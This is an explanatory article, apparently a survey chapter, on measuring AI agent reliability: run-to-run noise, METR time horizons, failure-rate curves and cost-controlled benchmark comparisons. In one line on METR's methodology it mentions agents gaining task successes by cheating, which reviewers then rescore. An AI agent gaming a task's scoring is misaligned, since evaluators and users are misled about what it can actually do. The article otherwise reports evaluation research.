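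### Are larger models less consistent?

The study found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model varies more from run to run because it has more ways to solve a problem, but they didn't test this explanation.

Claude 3 Haiku, one of the small models, is an exception. Its outcome consistency on GAIA was 0.84, equal to the top-ranked agent's, but it got only 12.9% of the questions right, and an agent that nearly always fails is bound to have consistent outcomes. Averaged over both benchmarks, its steps varied more than any other model's, in both the actions it took and their order, so it seems to have reached wrong answers in many different ways.

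Agents that succeed about half the time can be the most inconsistent, and the model with the lowest outcome consistency on the tracker, 0.55, has 50.3% accuracy. A model that improves from 15% to 50% accuracy may therefore become less consistent, whatever its size. Testing the conjecture properly would require comparing large and small models with similar accuracy.

### Repeated runs in other studies

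Rabanser and colleagues used a single scaffold for each benchmark, so their trend describes models more than the complete systems people use. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) varied the system. Their agents had to find a published scientific model and write the code to run it, for example to predict how RNA molecules fold. The researchers changed how much they told the agent, how it reasoned, how firmly the prompt asked it to check its work, how long it had, and which of three Qwen3.5 models it ran on. They ran each of the 432 resulting configurations five times on each of four tasks.

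In 42% of cases, and 72% for RNA folding, the same configuration on the same task finished in some runs and not in others. The time limits were only 5, 10 or 20 minutes, so many agents that failed to finish might have done so with more time. But scores varied a lot even among runs that finished and made a genuine attempt. Differences between configurations explained 46.1% of the variance, and differences between repeated runs of the same configuration explained the remaining 53.9%.

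The amount of information the agent was given affected its results more than the size of its model on all three tasks where the researchers could compare the two. A user may therefore gain more by writing a fuller brief than by paying for a bigger model. This ranking might not hold for every model, since the time limit mattered most when the researchers repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5. Asking the agent to verify its answer had almost no effect, but a tool that scored its current answer improved results on every task for both models that were given it.

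The fourth task shows that an agent can be consistently wrong. It had 152 multiple-choice questions about astronomy, and the specialist model available to the agent was weaker than the agent's own model. The agent's model could answer about 97% of the questions correctly by itself, but the agent used the specialist in 99.8% of runs, and average accuracy was about 69%. Outcome consistency was 0.91.

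An audit of a different kind of benchmark found a similar amount of noise. OpenClaw's *ClawBench* (2026) tests agents on office and programming chores, such as sorting an inbox or repairing a configuration file. In April 2026 its developers compared eight models on 40 tasks, with three runs per task, and attributed 47.3% of the variance in scores to run-to-run noise. On 21 of the tasks, scores varied at least as much between runs of the same model as between different models.

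The true share of noise is probably higher, because the developers measured the differences between models from averages of three runs, and each average still contains a third of a single run's noise variance. Subtracting this remaining noise raises the noise share to about 56%, close to Wiedmann and colleagues' figure.

OpenClaw then published a shorter set of 19 tasks, leaving out the noisiest. The developers report that this set ranks the eight models in the original order, but they chose the tasks partly because they preserved that order, so the match is not evidence that new runs would give the same ranking.

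### What noise does to a ranking

Comparing two agents on a single run each often puts them in the wrong order, because about half the variance in single-run scores is noise. Wiedmann and colleagues attribute 46.1% of that variance to real differences between configurations. If both the real differences and the noise are normally distributed, one run of each would misorder two randomly chosen configurations about 26% of the time. Averaging five runs of each raises the share due to real differences to 81% and reduces misordering to about 14%. Wiedmann and colleagues also recommend about five runs, but warn that the estimate for any single configuration remains uncertain even then.

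Using many tasks averages out some of the noise in a benchmark, but a few runs can still change the order of models with similar scores. On the airline tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82.1%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 80.8% and GPT-5.5 79.5%. If each model had 78 runs, those scores correspond to 64, 63 and 62 successes, so each model is only one success ahead of the next.

Noise also tends to inflate the top agent's score. Suppose eight equally good agents, roughly like GPT-5.5, each always get the same result on 21 of the 26 tasks and have a 50% chance of success on the other five. If each agent attempts every task once, the top scorer will on average score about six percentage points above its true success rate, and its score will probably fall when someone repeats the test.

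Rankings can change without any new runs. When OpenClaw's developers gave more weight to the tasks that best separated the models, Claude Opus 4.7 replaced Opus 4.6 in first place and GPT-5.4 fell from third to seventh. Running every task more often wouldn't show which ranking to use, because that depends on which tasks matter to the user.

More runs can't correct for changes in the system either. An update to the OpenClaw platform raised every model's score by 0.13 to 0.29, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score of GLM 5.1, an open model, fell from 0.79 to 0.33 within hours because its hosting service had sent the requests to a different provider. OpenClaw's developers therefore advise testers to record the platform version with every score and to treat scores from different versions as separate populations.

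## How does reliability change as tasks get longer?

Agents fail more often on long tasks than on short ones, partly because every extra step is another chance to go wrong. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. On a task with 100 steps, the chance that it gets them all right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To complete 90% of such tasks, it would have to get about 99.9% of its steps right.

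This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a single wrong step ruins the task. Agents that correct themselves break the second assumption. A coding agent may write a bug, see a test fail and fix it before handing over the work. If it repairs half of its mistakes, only 0.5% of steps do lasting damage, and it completes about 61% of 100-step tasks. If it repairs nine in ten, it completes about 90%. (Having several copies of a model vote on each step can have a similar effect.)

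In experiments cited by *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), earlier mistakes also raised the error rate on later steps, at least for models that answer without reasoning first. The accuracy of Qwen3, an open model that can reason before answering, stayed fairly stable up to the hundredth turn. Asking a model to reconsider doesn't always help, because the model sometimes replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

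Steps are also an awkward unit, since one agent may use a single command where another uses ten. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures task length by how long the task takes a person.

### METR's time horizon

An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it is likely to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method, which has four steps:

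1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. The original 170 tasks included looking up a fact on Wikipedia (1 minute), writing a script to convert data between formats (56 minutes) and speeding up a trading simulation (8 hours).
2. Agents attempt the same tasks, and a program scores the results. METR now does six runs per task.
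3. For each agent, the researchers fit a logistic curve, log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t), where p is the chance of success and t is the task's length. Every doubling of t multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, e^(−β).
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's August 2025 estimates that GPT-5 had a 50% success rate on tasks 2 hours 17 minutes long and an 80% success rate on tasks 25 minutes long. Those two points determine the whole curve of predicted success against task length. On that curve, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about 43%, so GPT-5's predicted success rate on a task of about four and a half hours is 36%.

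A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on every two-hour task. Among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

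METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, expanded the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It gave these 50% horizons:

| | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
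| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2.8 to 12 hours |

The 50% horizon of the best models had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The choice of tasks affects these rates. On the older suite, the horizon had doubled every 165 days since 2023 and every 109 days since 2024.

On 21 February 2026, METR's published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at a 50% success rate and 63 minutes at 80%. METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting on 3 March. On 5 March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the model's 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

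### Do agents have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's 50% horizon, or half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work therefore has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

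The model predicts the horizon at any success rate p, which is h × ln(p)/ln(0.5). For an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, that gives:

- 3.2 hours at 80%
- 1.5 hours at 90%
- 8.7 minutes at 99%
- 52 seconds at 99.9%

The 80% horizon should therefore be 0.32 times the 50% horizon for every agent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to 0.32, given the noise. The ratio was 0.18 for GPT-5 and 0.07 for Claude Opus 4.6, based on the February figures for the latter.

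Some of that gap probably came from the regularisation mistake METR corrected in March. Regularisation penalises steep fitted curves, and too strong a penalty flattens the curve and pushes the 80% point further below the 50% point. *The Ineliminable Anchor* gives METR's March figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the original tasks as about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.36, slightly above Ord's prediction. The measured ratios therefore neither confirm nor rule out the half-life model.

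### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

By then Ord had dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k). If k is 1, this is the half-life model. The failure rate falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord reported that k was below 1 for every model and typically about 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. He concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it has survived the early part of a task.

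That would help in deciding how closely to supervise an agent, but the curve doesn't establish it. Each task in METR's suite has a single length, so the curve compares short tasks with different, longer ones. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half ten hours, with a constant failure rate in each group. The average success rate would be 72% on one-hour tasks and 29% on eight-hour tasks, whereas a single constant failure rate that gave 72% success at one hour would give only 7% at eight. The failure rate never changes within any task, but it seems to fall as tasks get longer because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the group with the ten-hour half-life. Ord himself raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

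Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that, for the curves METR uses, if the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, only a rising failure rate could have produced the curve. If it is less than a quarter, a falling, constant or rising rate could have produced it, given the right mix of easy and hard tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's March ratio is above a quarter and GPT-5's earlier ratio is below it, but the error bars are too wide to draw a conclusion from either.

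Repeated runs provide better evidence. If the failure rate within each task is constant, four runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a four-hour task of the same kind. The task length at which all four runs succeed half the time should therefore be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon, whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's runs, in which that length was on average only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. One run of a task 2.3 times as long is then as risky as four runs of the original, so risk grows faster than length. In Zhao's model, this corresponds to a k of about 1.6, which means a rising failure rate, the opposite of Ord's conclusion.

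Even this result holds only if the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this in four experiments with two open reasoning models, asking for either a certain number of steps or twice as many. In all four, the models were less accurate on the shared steps when they had to do more. Much of the effect seems to come from the longer lists of data in the prompt. A long task can therefore be riskier from the start, even if the risk does not grow as the agent works.

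*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured reliability step by step and reports that failures accelerate as a run goes on. From an average reliability of 61% per step, it projects 42% success over eight steps and 24% over a hundred. If every step had a 61% chance of success, only about 2% of eight-step runs would succeed, so the projections presumably combine models or tasks with very different rates, which the average hides.

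On balance, the evidence for a falling failure rate is weak, and there is some evidence for a rising one. To know when to check on an agent, a company would have to look at where its own runs go wrong.

### What 99% reliability would require

The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same rate. In the original study, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213 days, and METR still describes the two trends as very similar. The ratio between them therefore stays roughly constant, while the gap in hours grows. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

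If so, a user who needs higher reliability must wait longer for agents that can handle tasks of a given length. In Ord's model, the 80% horizon is 1.6 doublings behind the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 6.1 doublings behind. At the original doubling time, the wait is nearly a year for 80% and about three and a half years for 99%. At 89 days per doubling, it is about five months for 80% and a year and a half for 99%.

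These waits depend on the half-life model being accurate at 99% reliability, where nobody has measured it. The table below shows the 99% horizon for an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, calculated from the three published ratios using both the logistic and the Weibull curve.

| Source of the ratio | 80% horizon | 99% horizon, logistic | 99% horizon, Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1.8 hours | 2.1 minutes | 1.0 minute |
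| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (March 2025) | 2.5 hours | 6.4 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (March 2026) | 3.6 hours | 21 minutes | 14 minutes |

The estimates range from 1 to 21 minutes, even though both curves in each row pass through the same two points. Fitting each curve to the data separately can make the difference much larger. Ord reports a Weibull estimate of the 99% horizon that is one-twentieth of the logistic estimate. The two curves fit about equally well overall, and he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

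METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If the scoring program wrongly rejects correct answers on 2% of tasks, even a perfect agent can't score above 98%.

For short tasks, the time a person needs is also a poor guide to whether an agent will succeed. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 26 models and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Many of the estimates in the table fall within that range.

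A user who needs a 99% success rate has to test for it directly. If an agent completes 300 independently chosen tasks without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its success rate on tasks of that kind is at least 99%. An airline would get better evidence from testing an agent on 300 real booking requests than from any published time horizon.

### Limits of the measurements

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons. The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. METR's reviewers rescore some successes that the agent got by cheating. The horizon doesn't account for the cost of the runs.

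METR based its task lengths on the times of skilled people who were new to each task. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real issues from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A two-hour task on METR's scale might therefore take an experienced employee 7 to 24 minutes. An employer who reads a two-hour horizon as two hours of an employee's work would greatly overestimate what an agent can do.

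For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human time and relied on an expert's estimate. People had completed timed attempts on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for errors in the human times. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so the speed of progress is much better established than any model's horizon.

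The suite is now largely too easy for the newest models. When an agent completes most of the long tasks, there is little data to show where its success rate drops to 50%, which is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) explains that METR excludes models above that limit when it fits the trend.

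In November 2026, METR published a new assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some of this work has no automatic test of success, so METR also reports how good the results are by human standards. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Claude Opus 5.5's performance was "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

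## Why should cost be controlled when agents are compared?

Most agents score higher when they can spend more on each task, so an agent may lead a ranking only because its developers gave it a larger budget. AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, solved almost no problems without retries, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2024) uses this example to argue that researchers should control for cost even if they don't care about money. Anyone can raise an agent's accuracy by running it again, and a score raised this way is no evidence of a better design.

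### Simple agents against elaborate ones

Kapoor and colleagues compared three published agents with three much simpler ones on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Each problem comes with example tests that an agent can run on its code, and separate tests decide whether the final answer is correct. When code failed an example test, the published agents did something elaborate. LDB debugged the code, Reflexion wrote down what had gone wrong before trying again, and LATS explored alternative solutions. The simple agents just made another attempt:

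- Retry ran the same model up to five times at temperature zero.
- Warming did the same but raised the temperature to 0.3 for the second and third attempts and 0.5 for the last two.
- Escalation started with a small model, Llama-3 8B, and moved up through GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 70B to GPT-4.

The researchers ran every agent five times on the whole benchmark and averaged the results:

| | Accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems |
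|---|---|---|
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| LDB (GPT-3.5) | 80.2% | $0.63 |

Warming matched the best version of LDB for less than 40% of the cost. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and scored lower. A single GPT-4 attempt did at least as well as LATS and Reflexion, although their score ranges over five runs overlapped. Results were similar with the older June 2023 GPT models, whose training data was less likely to include the problems.

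None of the papers that introduced the three agents reported cost as a main result, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared a new agent with simple baselines like these. So nobody could tell whether reflection and debugging helped, or whether the agents gained only from having more attempts.

This doesn't show that elaborate reasoning is useless, since HumanEval is easy and its example tests make retrying unusually effective. The final version of *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) adds a comparison of the kind it asks for, one that accounts for the computing each system used. In that comparison, OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, outperformed GPT-4o with retries and reflection.

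Developers can also consider cost when they design an agent. In a second experiment, the researchers used an automatic search to find prompts that used fewer tokens while maintaining an agent's accuracy on HotPotQA, a question-answering benchmark. The running cost fell by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama-3 70B. The searches cost $2.71 and $3.84, and the savings covered the search costs after about 1,350 questions.

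### The accuracy-cost frontier

Researchers compare agents by plotting their accuracy against their cost. An agent is on the accuracy-cost frontier (a Pareto frontier) if no other agent, or mix of agents, is both cheaper and more accurate.

Suppose agent A costs $0.50 a task and succeeds 40% of the time, agent B costs $3.00 and succeeds 60% of the time, and agent C costs $2.50 and succeeds 48% of the time. C is more accurate than A and cheaper than B, so neither beats it on both cost and accuracy. But a company could send each task to A or B at random, with equal probability. That mix would succeed 50% of the time at an average of $1.75 a task, which is more accurate and cheaper than C, so C is off the frontier.

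The expensive agent can get any share q of the tasks, which makes the average cost $0.50 + $2.50q and the accuracy 40% + 20% × q. As q goes from 0 to 1, these points form a straight line between the two agents. At the newcomer's price of $2.50, q is 0.8 and the mix succeeds 56% of the time, so the newcomer would need more than 56% to be on the frontier. The frontier can therefore never dip below a line between two agents on it, which is why Kapoor and colleagues require it to be convex. On HumanEval, this rule excludes the single GPT-4 attempt, because sending 76% of the problems to warming and the rest to escalation costs the same $1.93 and solves about 91%.

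Few companies would want to choose agents at random, since a customer whose request went to the cheap agent would still have only a 40% chance of success. The mix is useful mainly as a minimum standard for new agents. A company that can guess which tasks are hard should do better than the mix by sending only those to the expensive agent.

Frontiers can also show a much cheaper way to use the same model. On *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for designing software specifications, eight of 23 agents were on the frontier. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, 0.447 out of 1, at its maximum reasoning effort. At high effort, a lower setting, it scored 0.274 for $0.47 a task, which is 61% of the top score for 10% of the cost.

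### Cost per success

A frontier leaves several agents to choose from. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combined accuracy and cost into one number, the expected cost of getting a correct answer to a problem:

cost per success = cost of one attempt / probability of success

An agent with success probability R needs 1/R attempts on average to succeed once, if the attempts are independent. The cheap agent above costs $0.50 / 0.40 = $1.25 per success, and the expensive one costs $3.00 / 0.60 = $5.00.

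Retrying can also make the cheap agent more accurate than the expensive one. Suppose a perfect verifier, such as a complete set of tests, detects every failure at no cost, and the cheap agent tries again if its first attempt fails. It then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.6², or 64%. It needs the second attempt only 60% of the time, so its expected cost is $0.50 + 0.6 × $0.50 = $0.80. The expensive agent succeeds 60% of the time and costs $3.00. With up to five attempts, the cheap agent would succeed 92% of the time at an expected cost of $1.15.

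These results depend heavily on the verifier and on the attempts being independent. If nobody can tell which attempt worked, a second attempt doubles the cost and accuracy stays at 40%. Even a perfect verifier may be expensive. If an employee has to check every attempt, at a cost of c, the cheap agent costs ($0.50 + c) / 0.40 per success and the expensive one ($3.00 + c) / 0.60. The two are equal when c is $4.50, and above that the expensive agent is the better buy. A few minutes of a professional's time could easily cost that much. (Verifiers that make mistakes cause further problems.)

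Whether the tries are independent matters just as much. If the cheap agent solved the same 40% of tasks every time, two tries would still solve only 40%, at $0.80 a task, and the cost per success would rise to $2.00.

Repeated attempts by a real model are far from independent. On HumanEval, five independent GPT-4 attempts with a perfect verifier would have solved more than 99.99% of the problems. The retry strategy solved only 92.0% and the warming strategy only 93.2%, partly because some wrong answers passed the example tests and partly because the model kept failing on the same problems.

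Newer models show the same pattern. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Claude Opus 4 to GPT-5.4. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks, one long run solved 67.3% of tasks on average. Splitting the same token budget among ten shorter runs raised the share solved at least once to only 70.1%. If the runs were independent and every task equally hard, that result would mean each run succeeded only 11% of the time. More likely, the models nearly always fail on some tasks. Splitting the budget helped much more on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, where it raised the share solved from 41.7% to 60.6%. On all five benchmarks in the study, newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget.

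Erol and colleagues calculate cost per success separately for each problem, which keeps these differences visible. If the cheap agent has a 70% chance on half of its tasks and a 10% chance on the other half, its average is still 40%. But retrying until it succeeds costs an average of $0.71 on the easier tasks and $5.00 on the harder ones. The average across all tasks is $2.86, more than twice the $1.25 calculated from the overall success rate. If the agent never solves a problem, the cost per success for that problem is infinite.

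Cost per success also leaves out the harm that failures cause. The best HumanEval agent in the study by this measure was a single attempt by GPT-3.5, which was roughly 40 times cheaper per success than warming but failed on 26% of the problems. An airline whose agent failed one passenger in four would probably pay more for a more reliable one.

### Matching the measure to the decision

In *Metrics of Agent Ability*, published in July 2026, Tom Cunningham of METR starts from a curve of an agent's score at every level of spending. Most cost-aware measures pick out one feature of that curve. Suppose the cheap and expensive agents can use extra money only to work longer on a single attempt, with these success rates:

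| Spending per task | Cheap agent | Expensive agent |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 40% | 10% |
| $1 | 48% | 30% |
| $3 | 55% | 60% |
| $10 | 55% | 75% |

Four of METR's measures would rank them as follows:

- Score at fixed spending favours the cheap agent at $1 and the expensive one at $3. It suits a buyer with a set budget per task, or a researcher who wants to know which of two designs uses the same money better.
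- Score at the plateau, where more money stops helping, favours the expensive agent by at least 75% to 55%. It suits someone who needs to know what an agent can do at any realistic price. If the curve never flattens, there is no plateau to report.
- Spending at a fixed score favours the cheap agent if the target is 40%, which it reaches for $0.50. If the target is 60%, the expensive agent needs $3 and the cheap one never gets there. This measure suits a buyer with a minimum standard, and economists use it to track how fast a given ability gets cheaper.
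- Score net of cost depends on what a success is worth. At $5 per success, the cheap agent earns at most $1.50 a task after costs, and the expensive one $0.50. At $50 per success, the cheap agent earns at most $24.50 and the expensive one $27.50.

A company deciding whether to deploy an agent usually needs the score net of cost, because it also shows how much to spend. If a success is worth $5, the best budget for the cheap agent is $0.50, and if it is worth $50, the best budget is $3. But someone has to put a value on success, and on failure too if failures do harm. METR adds that this value may not rise evenly with the success rate. Going from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%, because a company might stop checking the work at 100%. One alternative scale, −log₁₀(1 − p), counts the nines in a success rate p, so 90% scores 1, 99% scores 2 and 99.9% scores 3.

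Other measures in METR's survey compare the agent's curve with a person's. One is the expenditure horizon, the budget up to which an agent does at least as well as a person with the same budget.

### The case against a fixed budget

Many evaluators want to know what an agent can do with more than a modest budget. A government worried about cyberattacks, for example, needs to know what a well-funded attacker could do with an agent, and a low spending cap could make a dangerous agent look harmless. The AI researcher Noam Brown argued in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the ICML conference in 2026, that single-number benchmarks obscure trends that matter for safety. He proposed evaluating models by plotting their performance against the amount of computing they use.

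AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) shows that a limit on tokens can make agents look much less capable than they are. For the best models on its cybersecurity tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the 80% time horizon from about two hours to 14. The higher limit also made the trend in time horizons over the past year about 60% steeper. Tasks that take people longer also tend to take agents more tokens, so a limit cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

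A larger token budget raises scores more on some benchmarks than on others. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, although they used only 12 of the problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, where evaluators already allow up to about 16 million tokens, raising the budget to 30 million added 0.3 points.

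These results count against using one low budget for every purpose, but they don't justify ignoring cost. A curve controls for cost more thoroughly than a single budget, because readers can compare agents at any level of spending. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting curves and comparing generations of models at matched budgets. Buyers need the curve too, since further gains at high budgets can be expensive. In AISI's earlier cybersecurity tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, so each further gain of that size took twice as many additional tokens as the one before.

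A buyer may also be unable to get the highest score on a curve. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 answers in one run and counted the run as a success if any of them was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the program told the agent whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when it didn't. A buyer would get even the 8.3-point gain only if someone could pick out the correct answer afterwards. It's reasonable to expect that of an attacker, who can see whether a break-in worked, but not of someone asking a question because they don't know the answer.

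Nobody can test an agent at every budget, so evaluators must choose where to stop. AISI is trying to find the smallest budget at which extra spending no longer lets a model do more. That limit will probably have to rise over time. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that the largest useful token budget has grown as models have improved. It finds no consistent trend in how much models gain per token, whereas AISI finds that newer models gain more from extra computing. Both findings could be right if newer models keep gaining up to larger budgets but don't gain more per token.

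### Dollars or tokens?

Another objection to cost-controlled rankings is that prices change, sometimes overnight, and different companies may charge different amounts for the same model. A ranking in dollars can go out of date even if the agents haven't changed. Kapoor and colleagues' answer is to publish token counts beside the dollar figures so that anyone can recalculate the costs.

*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) does this with logs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. It calculates the cost of each call to a model as

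C = (I − R − W) × p_I + R × p_R + W × p_W + O × p_O

where I is the number of input tokens, R the number of those read from the cache, W the number written to it and O the number of output tokens. Each p is the price of that type of token. The formula shows why a single total isn't enough. At Claude Fable 5.2's November 2026 prices, 2.5 million tokens would cost $0.50 if they were all cache reads and $100 if they were all output. Real runs fall between these extremes, but a cap on total tokens treats both kinds the same.

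Measuring cost in tokens alone avoids the problem fairly well when agents run on the same model and use the cache in similar ways. Kapoor and colleagues note that LATS would still cost over 50 times as much as warming if the price of GPT-4 changed, because nearly all of both bills came from GPT-4. Across models, though, tokens and dollars can give opposite rankings because prices per token differ. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) lists prices on 24 September 2026 of $60 per million output tokens for o1, $30 for GPT-5.5, $8 for o3 and $2.50 for Grok 4.20.

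On the benchmark *Science Prediction Universe* (November 2026), agents' average cost per run ranged from $0.22 to $65.91, a 300-fold difference, while input tokens varied only sevenfold. The cheapest agent used 2.6 times as many input tokens as OpenAI's Astra at its medium setting but cost about 2% as much. Claude Fable 5.1 used fewer input tokens than Claude Opus 5.5 but cost more, because most of its prices were 2.5 times as high and less of its input came from the cache.

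The amount of text in a token varies between model families because each divides text in its own way. *Switchcraft* (2026) found that the same prompts came to twice as many tokens for Qwen-3.5-9B as for OpenAI's GPT models.

The right unit of cost depends on the purpose of the comparison. Kapoor and colleagues recommend dollars for buyers, who have to pay the bill whatever the reason for it. For research on building better models, they advise against dollars, because prices fall over time and a large company may be able to charge less for reasons unrelated to its model. Researchers can control for the amount of computing used instead. A risk assessor may need both, since a budget in tokens makes an experiment easier to repeat and a price shows who could afford to do the same.

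Even an accurate price can mislead buyers if they use an agent differently from how it was benchmarked. In the NovelQA benchmark, models receive all the questions about a novel at once. Kapoor and colleagues compared giving the model the full text with retrieving only the relevant passages, and found the two methods about equally accurate. Retrieval cost half as much on the benchmark, but less than a twentieth as much when users asked their questions one at a time, because the full-text method had to process the whole novel again for every question. Caching would narrow that gap today. Most published costs also cover only the model. The figures in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* leave out hosting, external tools and human review, and when someone has to check the agent's work, the review may cost more than the tokens.

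## What do evaluations find when they count cost?

The most expensive agent is rarely the best value. In most evaluations that count cost, a much cheaper agent scores within a few points of it, and sometimes higher. Large differences in ability between models usually remain when cost is counted, although a tight spending limit can hide them.

### Nine benchmarks in 2025

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which Kapoor and colleagues introduced in October 2025, reports what each agent cost as well as how often it succeeded. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering web browsing, programming, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 at token prices from 24 September 2025.

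The most expensive agent was on the accuracy-cost frontier (where no alternative was both cheaper and more accurate) on only one of the nine benchmarks. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on it. The project's website, Princeton University's *HAL*, lists several cheap agents that matched or beat much more expensive ones. These costs are for a whole benchmark:

| | Expensive agent | Cheaper agent |
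|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web (using websites) | Claude Sonnet 4: 40.0%, $1,577 | GPT-5: 42.3%, $171 |
| τ-bench airline | Claude Opus 4.1: 54.0%, $180 | o4-mini: 56.0%, $11 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | o3: 9.2%, $111 | o4-mini: 9.2%, $1.74 |

The two agents in each row also used different scaffolds, so the savings don't come from the model alone. Paying more sometimes helped. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, GPT-5 solved 69.1% for $117, while o4-mini at low reasoning effort solved 53.1% for $25.

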